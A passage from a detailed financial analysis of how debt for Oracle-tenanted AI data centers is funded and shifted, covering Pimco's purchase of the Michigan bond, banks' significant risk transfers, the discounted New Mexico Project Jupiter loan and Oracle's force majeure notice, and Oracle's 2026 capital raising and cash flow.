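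Another data-center bond gives an idea of how much Oracle's credit added to the cost of borrowing for the Michigan campus. In February 2026, Fleet Data Centers sold $3.8 billion of bonds at 5.875% for a Nevada site leased to a company rated AA- and worth more than $3 trillion. At that rate, Related Digital would save about $228 million a year during the interest-only period. Oracle's weaker rating is probably the main cause of the gap, though some of it must come from the size of the Michigan bond and from market changes in the two months between the sales.

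### Why Pimco could hold what a bank could not

A bank funds itself largely with deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice. If it lent at a fixed 7.5% until 2045 and interest rates rose sharply, it could be paying more for its funding than the bond earned. A life insurer, by contrast, has promised pensions and other payments decades ahead, so it needs investments that pay out over a similar period. Many bond funds also want long fixed-rate debt, often because they manage money for insurers and pension schemes.

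Capital rules also differ for banks, asset managers and insurers. JPMorgan would need about $1.15 billion of common equity to hold $10 billion of ordinary corporate debt. Pimco needs no comparable capital because its clients own the bonds and bear the losses. Insurers must hold capital, but the amount depends largely on a bond's credit rating and can be lower than a bank's for investment-grade debt.

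Pimco's limits are also separate from the banks', and it can split its purchase among many funds and accounts, each with its own rules. A diversified American mutual fund, for example, may invest no more than 5% of its assets in any one issuer, though this limit covers only three-quarters of its portfolio. The issuer here is the Michigan project company, so Oracle's own bonds count separately.

The Next Web, citing the brokerage TD Cowen, attributes the banks' absence partly to doubts about demand for AI computing. Lending caps seem at least as important. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Crédit Agricole all helped sell the bond, which let them earn fees without keeping the debt for years. Their role in the sale is more consistent with banks having reached their caps than with a general loss of confidence in data centers, though it doesn't prove that they would have kept the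 debt if they had had room.

Pimco has taken on considerable concentration risk itself. It was already a major investor in Meta's Louisiana data center, and it now owns about 70% of the Michigan bond, too much to sell quickly without pushing down the price. A single dominant holder may help Related Digital if it needs to renegotiate, since the terms of a bond with hundreds of owners can be very hard to change.

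Banks can also use the same market to get rid of loans they have already made. In August 2026, a group led by Morgan Stanley planned to refinance $15 billion of debt for a Texas campus with bonds as soon as the developer had drawn the loans, according to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026). Google is backing that project and Anthropic is the tenant, so the debt does not count toward any lender's limit on exposure to Oracle.

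### How a significant risk transfer works

In a significant risk transfer, the bank keeps a group of loans, and investors agree to cover the first losses on them, up to a fixed amount. Outside Europe, people often call it a synthetic risk transfer. The investors usually pay that amount upfront by buying notes from the bank. The bank pays them a yearly premium and repays the notes, minus any losses, when the deal ends.

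Return to the bank that failed to sell $4 billion of construction loans, and suppose Vantage or another developer has drawn the money in full. Babu, Chui and Stephanou (2026), in *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers*, an article published by the Bank for International Settlements, give 12.5% as the typical share of a loan pool that American banks protect. Here that would be $500 million. The deal would work as follows:

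1. The bank chooses the $4 billion of loans and agrees with investors on what counts as a loss.
2. Investors buy $500 million of notes, and the cash serves as collateral.
3. The bank pays a premium. At 8%, that is $40 million a year out of the $100 million it earns on the loans at a margin of 2.5 percentage points.
4. If a borrower defaults, the bank deducts the loss from what it owes the investors. It bears any losses beyond $500 million itself.

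Before the deal, the loans tied up $460 million of common equity, using JPMorgan's requirement of 11.5%. Afterward, the cash fully covers the first $500 million of losses, and American rules allow a risk weight as low as 20% on the remaining $3.5 billion. The bank then needs only about $80 million of equity. The deal frees $380 million and costs $40 million a year, or about 10.5% of the freed capital. That is worthwhile only if the bank can earn more than that on the capital or badly wants less risk.

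European banks usually arrange the layers differently. In an example from Babu, Chui and Stephanou, a bank with €1 billion of loans keeps the first 1% of losses and sells protection on the next 7%. Its required capital drops from €82 million to €33 million, and its yearly income falls from €30 million to €25 million.

The gain in capital is less useful at the Oracle campuses, where the banks' own caps were the more likely obstacle. If a bank subtracts only the protected amount from its exposure, a transfer on $4 billion of loans frees $500 million of room under its cap, whereas selling half the loans would free $2 billion. The bank could free more room by treating the remaining $3.5 billion as safer, but that would be risky if all the loans depend on Oracle's rent.

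### Which banks have tried it, and which have finished?

*Morgan Stanley considers offloading some of its data-center exposure* (Duarte, Seligson and Scigliuzzo, 2025) reported in December that the bank had held early talks with investors about a risk transfer on loans to AI infrastructure businesses. The bank declined to comment. Two months earlier, it was selling a risk transfer of perhaps $750 million on $6 billion of loans to private market funds, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Plans SRT Tied to $6 Billion Private Market Loans* (2025).

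In May 2026 the Financial Times named JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and SMBC among the banks looking at loan sales and risk transfers for data centers, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026). In late November, Semafor reported that Citigroup and JPMorgan were trying to shed AI-related debt and that some banks were pitching risk transfers, according to Nadig's *AI Risk Is 'Moving Somewhere Harder to See'*. Citigroup declined to comment. Part of this may be routine, because banks often tidy their balance sheets in December. As of December 1, the size of the portfolios and the identity of the investors were not public, according to iProUP's *JPMorgan y Citi activan una estrategia para blindarse ante la deuda* (2026).

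Two other banks have completed risk transfers that include data centers. Nadeau reports in *Investors Warn Data Center SRTs Function as Asset Gathering* that Canada's TD Bank transferred to Blackstone the first 8% of losses, or $160 million, on a $2 billion pool of data-center and other assets. Spain's BBVA completed a transfer on €2 billion of infrastructure loans, roughly 30% of them to technology, media and telecommunications projects, including some data centers.

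EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) links to a late-November report that BBVA was still discussing a risk transfer covering about $547 million of data-center loans, in a portfolio of around €2 billion. This sounds like an earlier stage of the same deal, but it could be a second one.

Neither completed deal has a reported link to Oracle. No completed transfer of data-center risk by JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, SMBC or Citigroup has been reported, so this method has probably done little so far to reduce risk at the banks with the largest Oracle loans.

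Some banks have avoided most of the risk from the start by underwriting only part of a loan. In October 2026, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs offered investors $5 billion of loans for Volta, a new AI cloud company, but underwrote only $1.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, Goldman Curb Exposure on $5 Billion Volta AI Loan Sale*. If investors rejected the other $3.7 billion, Volta would be short of money, but the banks would not have to lend it.

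### What investors object to

Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital told the Financial Times that data-center transfers differ from ordinary ones because there are few operators, the loans are "extremely concentrated" and construction can go wrong. He expected to earn more for taking that risk.

The $4 billion example shows why concentration is such a problem. Suppose the bank had made 100 loans of $40 million to unrelated companies, and lenders lose 40% of a loan when a borrower defaults. It would take 32 defaults to use up the $500 million. Now suppose there are four loans of $1 billion, each for a different data center:

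| Defaults among the four loans | Total loss | Investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $400 million | $400 million | nothing |
| Two | $800 million | $500 million | $300 million |
| All four | $1.6 billion | $500 million | $1.1 billion |

One failure would cost the investors 80% of their money. If Oracle rented all four sites and stopped paying, the investors would lose everything and the bank would still bear most of the losses. An ordinary premium would be too low to compensate investors for that risk, and the deal would give the bank weak protection against its most serious risk, a default by Oracle at all four sites.

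The early record is hard to judge because many of the sites are unfinished and many of the loans are new. Nadeau's sources say that loans for sites in development or under construction often make up 50% to 70% of data-center portfolios. They also worry about power shortages and tenants' ability to leave their leases. With new loans, investors can collect a year of premiums before any trouble appears.

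Despite these objections, investors have accepted lower premiums for data-center deals (7% to 9%) than for infrastructure deals in general (8% to 12%), according to Nadeau. His sources think large asset managers are buying mainly to invest more money and earn fees on it, sometimes when they already own stakes in the same projects. That is plausible, but investors who want higher premiums have a reason to complain about rivals who accept lower ones. The low premiums could also mean that the completed deals contained safer loans than a pool of Oracle campuses would.

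### Where the risk goes

None of these methods makes Oracle or OpenAI more likely to pay. The Michigan bond put most of the risk on Pimco's clients, who cannot demand repayment from the project company before it is due. This is probably safer for the financial system than leaving the risk with banks, but pension savers may not know that part of their retirement fund depends on a data center in Saline Township.

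Some of the risk that banks transfer can end up back in the banking system. A fund that buys one bank's notes to protect it may borrow the money from another bank, so heavy losses at the fund could hurt its lender. Bloomberg reported that when JPMorgan arranged protection on $20 billion of its loans, some of the risk ended up at rival banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, has warned that bank lending to private credit funds undermines these transfers, according to *FSB warns of ‘circles of risks’ in bank risk transfer deals*. Babu, Chui and Stephanou consider the danger modest for now. They estimate that investors in the whole market have borrowed only around €10 billion against their holdings, though they stress that the data are poor.

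The protection can also expire before the loans do. Transfers last three to five years on average, while Vantage could extend its loans to six. Banks usually match the two periods, but if Vantage extended the loans because it could not refinance them, a bank with a shorter transfer would lose its protection just as the loans became riskier.

A bank that expects to pass on its risk may also lend less carefully. In *Datacenter Mortgages and Originate-to-Distribute*, Gete and Mercader (2026) studied 550 American data centers with mortgages. Data centers financed by the banks they judged most likely to sell loans carried about 3.5 times as much debt per square foot as the others, after adjusting for size, location and year. The result is preliminary, and those banks also finance the largest projects. AI data centers have far more expensive power and cooling equipment per square foot than older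 ones, which could explain part of the gap. Gete and Mercader also inferred each bank's tendency to sell from its balance sheet and did not track what happened to each loan.

The market for these transfers is small compared with Oracle's construction loans. To cover losses of up to 12.5% of the $66 billion in bank loans for the data centers in Wisconsin, New Mexico and Abilene, Texas, investors would have to put up $8.25 billion, more than a third of what they put into all such deals worldwide in 2024. The banks would still bear any losses above $8.25 billion.

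## What happened to the $18 billion loan for the New Mexico campus?

About 20 banks made the loan in November 2025 and planned to sell part of it, but the sale stalled. By September 2026, banks were quoting the debt at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. The campus still had no gas pipeline and no air permit for its power plant, and Oracle had formally warned the developer that it might delay some of its rent payments.

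### The loan and the stalled sale

The borrower is a project company of Stack Infrastructure, which Blue Owl owns. Its 1,400-acre campus, Project Jupiter, is at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, near the Texas border. SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG led the loan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). These banks had already recruited others and wanted further buyers to commit by late November, according to Power Progress' *Banks back $18bn Oracle-linked data centre project in US*. The terms under discussion matched those of the Vantage loans, at 2.5 percentage points over SOFR for four to six years.

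That month, a banker told Octus that Oracle was a strong tenant and that the market generally supported the deal. Octus expected the $18 billion to include bonds, likely with an investment-grade rating, and the banker thought the deal might not happen until early 2026. If the banks intended to replace some of the loan with bonds that soon, they hadn't managed to by September, when about $18 billion of loans was still outstanding.

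According to CNA, the Financial Times reported on September 18, 2026 that buyers were worried about Oracle's growing debt and weakening credit, and that banks had to keep more of the loan than they had planned. Santander and Jefferies were among the banks quoting prices for the loan. Neither they nor Oracle responded to Reuters.

At least one bank sold some of the loan at a loss, which a quoted price alone wouldn't prove. HSBC sold $300 million of it at a steep discount in November, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. That was less than 2% of the total.

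### What 90 cents on the dollar means

If the 20 banks held equal shares, each would have $900 million of the loan. A bank that sold its share at 90 cents on the dollar would lose $90 million, equal to four years of income from the loan's margin over SOFR if Stack had drawn the full amount. At the quoted prices, the loss on the whole loan would be $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion.

A bank can avoid recording most of that loss by keeping the loan. Under American accounting rules, a bank that intends to keep a loan generally values it at the amount owed, minus an allowance for expected losses, while one that intends to sell must write the loan down if the market price is lower. Banks that expect full repayment therefore have a good reason to stop trying to sell.

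Selling is also awkward because Stack draws the money in stages. Suppose a bank has committed $100 million and Stack has drawn $40 million. The buyer takes over the $40 million loan and must lend the other $60 million when Stack asks for it. At a price of 90 cents on the dollar, the seller normally gives up 10% of the full commitment, or $10 million, so the buyer pays only $30 million for the $40 million loan.

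The next table shows what a buyer in September 2026 could earn each year if Stack had drawn the full amount and paid 6.5% interest. The loan had roughly three years left, or five with both extensions.

| Price per dollar of debt | Repaid after three years | Repaid after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 cents | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| 90 cents | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| 91 cents | 10.1% | 8.8% |

In *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*, an interview by the local public broadcaster KRWG, Dr. Erickson estimated a slightly lower return of 8.5% to 9.5%, assuming the buyer would wait out the loan's full term of four to six years.

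The discount also partly protects the buyer from losses. If a buyer paid 90 cents per dollar of debt, collected interest for three years and then recovered only 70 cents of each dollar owed, it would get back 89.5 cents in total and almost break even. A bank that had lent the full dollar would lose 10.5 cents.

### Fuel cells, a pipeline and an air permit

The campus will generate its own electricity. The original plan relied on gas turbines and diesel generators, but Oracle (2026) announced in April that it would instead use up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. The fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Oracle expects them to emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than the turbines and to use very little water.

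The new design addressed two of local opponents' main complaints, emissions and water use. It also required an updated air permit application. Public comment on the new version opened in June, according to Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026).

The fuel cells still need gas, which is to come through a 17-mile pipeline that Energy Transfer is developing. The pipeline's target date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027 because the state repeatedly refused permission, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026). ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026) attributes the refusals to New Mexico's State Land Office. The new date looks optimistic unless the developers get permission or find another route.

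In August, the New Mexico Supreme Court temporarily halted proceedings on the air permit and on the use of water for construction, then rejected the challenges and lifted the halt in mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable. The hearing officer, Max Shepherd, had meanwhile stepped aside after environmental groups sought to disqualify him, so the state had to replace him before the hearing could continue.

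Oracle also responded to allegations that some people had submitted comments improperly through a website supporting the project. It said the site had forwarded every comment to the state, including hundreds that opposed the campus.

On October 19, the developers were still waiting for a decision on the air permit and had not started building the power plant (Gentin 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). Work on the rest of the campus was under way when a local television crew visited that month (Casillas 2026, *ABC-7 gets behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site*), and Oracle had awarded more than $994 million of contracts in New Mexico (Lopez 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*). The lenders could therefore end up with finished buildings that have no electricity.

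The campus has also cost more than expected, which Hess (2026), in *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns*, attributed to local concerns about its energy needs. Estimates of the total cost vary widely because they cover different things. Erickson put it at about $22 billion by 2028, close to the combined value of the loan and Blue Owl's equity. The often-quoted $165 billion is far more than the buildings could cost and presumably includes many years of computing equipment.

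Doña Ana County has a financial interest in the project. S&P Global reported in February that the county is issuing industrial revenue bonds for the campus. A county that issues such bonds usually takes title to the property and leases it back, which reduces the company's property tax without making the county liable for the debt. Erickson said the county's gross receipts tax, a kind of sales tax, had risen from a base of $20 million to about $100 million, although some of that goes to the state. Much of the increase will disappear when construction ends, or sooner if the project stops. But the county can't remove the main obstacles, because the state controls the air permit and access to state land.

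### What rent could Oracle delay?

Bloomberg revealed Oracle's force majeure notice on September 24. A company uses such a notice to formally claim that events beyond its control may excuse or delay its obligations. Oracle wanted protection in case the campus missed its planned 2028 opening.

*Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) has the fullest account of the lease, which one unnamed person gave to Reuters. According to this person, Oracle is responsible for securing power, must pay the debt costs, and cannot end the lease under any circumstances. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9% a year during development and expects about 11% once the campus is complete. The notice would extend the period of lower, development-stage rent, so Blue Owl would start receiving the higher rent later, but for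 as many years as planned.

The delay could last three years if both sides agree, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Oracle would still owe interim costs and the full term of the lease, and the notice does not put the loan in default.

These terms allow a rough estimate of what Oracle could put off. The example below assumes that Stack has drawn the whole loan, pays 6.5% interest, and, once the campus opens, repays the debt in equal installments over a 17-year lease. The actual schedule is private.

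| Oracle's yearly cost | Before opening | First year after opening |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on $18 billion | $1.17 billion | $1.17 billion |
| Repayment of the debt | none | $0.61 billion |
| Blue Owl's return | $0.27 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Total | $1.44 billion | $2.11 billion |

Oracle could delay about $670 million a year, a third of the full payment. It would still pay about $1.4 billion a year, or $4.3 billion over three years, for a campus that earned it nothing. Oracle would owe the same number of years of full rent afterward, so each year of delay would add $1.4 billion to its total bill.

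*$ORCL's New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms* (Mark, 2026), a blog summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a clause that obliges Oracle to pay whether or not the site has power. This is much harsher than an ordinary lease, and it seems to conflict with a right to delay rent under force majeure. The two are consistent if the clause prevents Oracle from canceling or reducing what it owes, while force majeure changes only when the higher rent begins.

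Blue Owl might have grounds to contest the notice. Force majeure normally covers events outside a party's control, and Oracle was responsible for the power supply and itself changed the design in April. Oracle could reply that it did not control the State Land Office or the courts, and that the original turbines would also have needed gas. So far, Blue Owl has shown no sign of contesting the notice, and said that it, Stack and Oracle "remain fully aligned" and that the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments.

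### Is the notice routine?

There is a good case that the force majeure notice is routine. Large construction contracts commonly have force majeure clauses, and many require a party to give notice promptly or lose its rights. Peck compared the notice to an "FYI" to the developer because it canceled nothing. Erickson thought the news coverage had probably overstated the notice's importance, but he also thought the campus was increasingly unlikely to be finished by 2028.

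RBC Capital Markets was more concerned, writing that the notice "signals the company's own risk assessment has shifted enough to warrant legal cover." This seems right. Even a routine notice can concern a serious problem, and Oracle had little reason to send this one unless it thought a delay was plausible.

Oracle said the same day that the project "remains on our planned schedule." A person familiar with the notice told Reuters that the project was running a year late, according to Mint's *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*. Oracle may have meant the buildings, which were going up, while the source meant the date when the campus could operate. The operating date matters more to lenders, and the unbuilt power plant makes the source's account easier to believe.

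Two weeks earlier, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk had told analysts that the project would not affect its forecasts for fiscal 2027, according to ABC Money. This was only mildly reassuring, because fiscal 2027 ends in May 2027 and a campus due to open in 2028 would have brought in no revenue by then. A delay would be more likely to hurt fiscal 2029, when Oracle expects more than $30 billion of free cash flow.

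Some investors saw an advantage in the notice. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company wouldn't want to make lease payments on a project that doesn't exist yet. Peck suggested that owners of Oracle's own bonds might be reassured by the company's ability to push back. But if Reuters' source described the lease correctly, Oracle has little room to push back and will still have to make most of the lease payments if the project is delayed.

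### How much of the discount is due to Oracle?

The price of the loan reflects Oracle's credit, the permits, the risk of a late opening, and too few buyers in the loan market. Erickson mentioned all four, though he treated the late opening as part of the permit problem, and he did not estimate how much each contributed.

If the loan has about four years left, midway between its shortest and longest remaining life, a discount of 10 cents on the dollar adds roughly 2.5 percentage points a year to the buyer's return, doubling the margin over SOFR to 5 points. Higher interest rates explain little of the discount because the loan's rate rises with SOFR.

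Oracle's weaker credit could explain more than half of it. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt roughly quadrupled between late September 2025 and late March 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. By late March it was about 2 points a year, so it had risen by around 1.5 points. Some of that rise came before the banks agreed the loan's terms, so 1.5 points is too high an estimate of the change since then. But S&P did not cut Oracle's rating until July, after that period.

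The shortage of buyers could also explain about half of the discount. With many banks at their limits for Oracle, sellers have to approach funds that want higher returns. The credit fund in the Vantage example, which wanted 8% a year, would pay only about 95 cents on the dollar even for a safe loan.

Another loan shows that investors would buy data-center debt at the right price. In the summer of 2026, CoreWeave struggled to sell a $2.6 billion data-center loan backed by leases to companies with junk ratings or no rating. It raised the margin to 5.5 points and cut the price to 96 or 97 cents on the dollar, according to Octus' *CoreWeave gets caught in an AI implosion*. Orders then reached $9 billion, the Financial Times reported. With the discount spread over four years, the loan paid 6.3 to 6.5 points over its benchmark. At 90 cents, the New Mexico loan's spread was closer to that level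 than to its original 2.5 points, even though Oracle still had an investment-grade rating.

The estimates for Oracle's credit and the lack of buyers add up to more than the whole discount. They overlap, since a bank may lower its limit for Oracle because Oracle's credit has weakened. Even so, little of the discount is left to attribute to the permits and the late opening. The notice also probably had little effect on the quotes, since the Financial Times published them six days before the notice became public, although traders already knew about the pipeline and the court cases.

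The lease also protects the lenders from some of the cost of a delay. If Oracle pays the debt costs even when the campus opens late, a delay shouldn't interrupt the lenders' interest payments. The delay would mainly make it harder for Stack to replace the loan, which falls due in late 2029, or in late 2031 with both extensions. If the campus opened a year late, in 2029, Stack would have only a few months of operation to show bond investors before the 2029 due date. If it opened three years late, it would open in 2031, the year of the final deadline.

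A permanent refusal of gas or the air permit would be much worse, because the buildings would lose much of their value as collateral and the lenders would have to rely almost entirely on Oracle. The permit risk therefore makes Oracle's credit matter more, which is another reason nobody can divide the discount neatly between the two.

When the notice became public, investors demanded much higher yields on notes that finance other data centers with Oracle as a tenant, but the increase partly reversed by the end of the day, according to Peck. The Michigan bond paid 7.5% when it sold in April, while a buyer of the New Mexico loan could earn around 9% or more in September. Some of that gap may reflect New Mexico's permits, but S&P also cut Oracle's rating and interest rates rose between the two dates.

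The best comparison would be with the Vantage loans in Texas and Wisconsin, which have the same tenant, margin and term. If those loans also traded near 90 cents on the dollar, New Mexico's permits would explain very little of the discount, but if they traded near 97 cents, the permits and the delay would probably explain most of it.

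## How much money does Oracle itself need, and how much has it raised?

Oracle raised $70 billion from investors in 2026, half in bonds and half in stock, and says it will need no more from them before June 2030, except to refinance old debt. In April, Morgan Stanley's analysts had estimated that it would need $100 billion or more for 2027 and the first half of 2028 alone. Oracle's figure is lower partly because it covers only bond and share sales. Oracle also expects money from its customers, credit from its suppliers, and much stronger cash flow by 2028.

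### Oracle buys the chips

Because developers borrow for the buildings, the vast majority of Oracle's own capital spending goes on equipment, according to the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* of December 2025. Oracle buys the equipment late in construction so that it can start charging customers soon afterward. If a building is late, Oracle can therefore delay much of its spending, but its revenue is delayed too.

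Oracle planned to spend $50 billion in fiscal 2026 but spent $55.7 billion. In June 2026 it forecast up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, according to CNA's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*. Chief financial officer Hilary Maxson said that Oracle would pay $70 billion of this itself and that customers would repay the other $20 billion to $25 billion. She did not say how quickly they would repay it.

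### The February plan

On February 1, 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that calendar year. About half would come from a single bond sale. The rest would come from stock, including a modest amount of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares. Oracle would sell up to $20 billion of ordinary shares gradually on the stock exchange, through an at-the-market program.

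Within days Oracle had sold $30 billion of bonds and preferred stock, including $25 billion of bonds. Investors had ordered far more than was on offer. Bloomberg (2026) had reported that the sale might be the largest by a highly rated company since Meta's $30 billion offering the year before.

Rudegeair and Jin wrote in the Hindustan Times that the plan made lenders more comfortable. A bank considering a loan to one of Vantage's project companies had to judge whether Oracle could pay rent for 15 years or more. To do that, it needed some idea of how much Oracle would borrow in the meantime, which the plan provided. Oracle also said it expected to sell no more bonds in 2026, so buyers had less reason to fear that a second sale would lower the value of the bonds they had just bought.

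Raising money through stock helped lenders too, because Oracle never has to repay that money. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* reported that some analysts praised the balance of debt and equity. It also asked whether $50 billion would be enough.

### From $50 billion to $70 billion

It was not enough. The table shows what Oracle has sold since it signed the OpenAI contract.

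| Date | What Oracle sold | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | bonds | $18 billion |
| February 2026 | bonds | $25 billion |
| February 2026 | convertible preferred stock | $5 billion |
| June to August 2026 | ordinary shares, sold gradually | $20 billion |
| November 2026 | bonds | $10 billion |
| November 2026 | ordinary shares | $10 billion |

In June, Oracle (2026) said it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027. Only half of this was new, because the other $20 billion was the share sale it had planned in February and had not yet begun in March. It also said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so any borrowing that fiscal year would wait until January to May 2027.

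At an investor meeting in Las Vegas on October 28, Oracle (2026) promised to raise at most another $20 billion from the capital markets through fiscal 2030, split evenly between debt and equity. Maxson called this "the final amount needed", according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. Investors had known about the $20 billion since June, but not that Oracle did not plan to ask for more after that.

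Oracle set out to raise the whole sum five days later, on November 2. Orders for the bonds peaked at $38 billion, nearly four times the amount for sale, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Oracle had to offer interest of 7% to 8.65%, depending on the term. It sold the shares at $116 each, which comes to about 86 million new shares, or 3% of the company. By November 20 the shares were worth almost 13% less, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026).

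When Oracle sold bonds in November, it departed from what it had told investors in February, March and June, as the German financial site AktienCheck pointed out in *Oracle Anleihen* (2026). Oracle had said only that it did not "expect" to borrow more, and the new bonds fitted within the $40 billion it had announced for fiscal 2027. It borrowed earlier than planned, perhaps because its borrowing costs were climbing. But a bank relying on the February plan would have expected Oracle to sell $25 billion of bonds in 2026, and Oracle sold $35 billion.

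That makes the October promise a little harder to trust. But Oracle worded it more firmly, as a commitment, and breaking it would probably hurt the company's standing with investors more.

### Getting someone else to pay for the chips

Oracle's promise covers only the capital markets. In the same announcement, it said that customers bringing their own hardware, customer prepayments and vendor financing would reduce the cash it needed upfront. It had also told analysts in December 2025 that suppliers might lease it chips instead of selling them. The table shows how Oracle's obligations differ under each method for $10 billion of chips, assuming five equal yearly lease payments at 8% interest.

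| How Oracle gets $10 billion of chips | What Oracle owes afterward |
|---|---|
| It sells bonds and buys the chips | $10 billion to bondholders, plus interest |
| The customer buys the chips and supplies them | the service of running them, but nothing for the chips |
| The customer pays in advance and Oracle buys the chips | computing that the customer has already paid for |
| The supplier lets Oracle pay later (vendor financing) | up to $10 billion to the supplier, usually plus interest |
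| The supplier leases the chips to Oracle | about $2.5 billion a year for five years |

Oracle's lenders are safest when the customer supplies the chips, because Oracle doesn't borrow to buy them or lose money if they become obsolete. Oracle presumably earns less from these contracts, since the customer pays only for the building, the power and Oracle's labor. Oracle still owes the developer rent if the customer leaves and takes its chips.

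A prepayment is closer to a loan, and Oracle accounts for it partly as one, according to *ORGANIZATION AND SIGNIFICANT ACCOUNTING POLICIES* (2026), a note to its annual accounts. If a customer pays $10 billion two years before Oracle provides the computing, and Oracle's borrowing rate is 7%, Oracle records about $1.45 billion of interest expense over the two years and then $11.45 billion of revenue when it delivers. It receives only the original $10 billion in cash. Prepayments therefore improve Oracle's cash flow now but weaken it later, when Oracle has to provide the computing without receiving any more cash.

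Vendor financing and leases are debts in the ordinary sense because Oracle has to pay cash on fixed dates whether or not its customers pay. Oracle counts both, along with borrowings, toward its fiscal 2029 target of keeping net debt below 3.5 times its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. It does not list customer prepayments, so it could take in many billions of dollars this way without moving further from the target.

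Customer prepayments and customer-supplied hardware may do little to help Oracle finance the OpenAI contract, which is older than most of the contracts behind Oracle's $75 billion of such hardware. Oracle can hold a new customer's prepayment for a while, but it eventually has to spend the money on that customer's chips, not OpenAI's.

### The quarter to August 2026

In its most recent published accounts, Oracle (2026) reported $23.1 billion of cash from operations for the three months to August 31, 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Nearly half of it was prepayments from customers.

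| Oracle's cash, June to August 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operations, without the large prepayments | +11.7 |
| Large customer prepayments | +11.4 |
| New shares | +19.9 |
| Capital spending | −28.5 |
| Repayment of debt | −4.2 |
| Dividends | −1.6 |
| Net repayment of short-term financing for equipment | −0.8 |
| Other items | −0.3 |
| Change in cash | +7.6 |

The prepayments covered 40% of the quarter's capital spending. Without them, Oracle's free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion instead of minus $5.4 billion. Oracle's own figure for capital spending after prepayments and short-term financing was $18.0 billion. This is about a quarter of the $70 billion that Maxson said Oracle would bear over the full year, so spending is roughly on plan.

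It would be a mistake to multiply $23.1 billion by four to estimate the full year, because the prepayments may not continue at this pace. If the prepayments are what Maxson meant by repayments from customers, Oracle received around half of the year's total in the first three months. The first quarter is also strong for cash every year, because many customers renew their software support then.

Vendor financing had so far contributed little. Short-term equipment financing provided a net $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026, but in this quarter Oracle repaid more than it received. If vendor financing is to cover much of the cost of the build-out, most of it either came after August or is still to come.

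Oracle's lenders did benefit from the share sale. In three months, shareholders' equity rose from $43.1 billion to $67.2 billion and borrowings fell from $129.5 billion to $125.3 billion, so debt went from three times equity to a little under twice. The November bonds raised borrowings to about $135 billion, though the shares Oracle sold with them also added to equity.

### $100 billion or $20 billion?

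Morgan Stanley's estimate covers January 2027 to June 2028. Within a month, that matches the second half of Oracle's fiscal 2027 and all of fiscal 2028, the years when Oracle expects its spending to peak. Rudegeair and Jin reported that Oracle still had to raise the estimated total on top of its plan for 2026.

The analysts' calculations are not public, but simple assumptions give a similar number. Suppose that over those 18 months Oracle spends $142.5 billion, or $95 billion a year, and pays $9.4 billion in dividends, while its operations bring in $48 billion, the same rate as in fiscal 2026. It would be about $104 billion short. Morgan Stanley may have used a different method, especially as Oracle did not publish the $95 billion figure until June. For the need to be so large, customers would have to pay for almost none of the equipment, and the new data centers would have to add nothing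 to Oracle's cash.

Both assumptions now look too pessimistic. If customers paid for $25 billion of equipment a year, the shortfall would drop to about $66 billion. Oracle had $37 billion of cash and securities at the end of August, and it has since raised another $20 billion. Its cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled in the year to August, and it should bring in more cash as more data centers open.

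In February, many analysts expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until around 2030, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oracle to Raise Up to $50 Billion in 2026*, which cites Bloomberg data. In October they still expected it to be deeply negative in fiscal 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Forecasts $30B Cash Flow By FY29, Helping Calm AI Capex Concerns*. By contrast, Oracle forecasts more than $30 billion for that year. Oracle and its critics disagree largely about when the data centers will start to pay for themselves.

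In July, S&P forecast that Oracle would have a cash shortfall of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027, and by the end of August the shortfall had reached $5.4 billion. S&P's forecast provides a test of Oracle's promise that doesn't rely on the company's own figures.

| Oracle's cash to May 2027, using S&P's forecast | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities on August 31, 2026 | 37.1 |
| Bonds and shares sold in November | +20.0 |
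| Rest of the fiscal 2027 shortfall | −36.6 |
| Three quarterly dividends | −4.7 |
| Left on May 31, 2027 | 15.8 |

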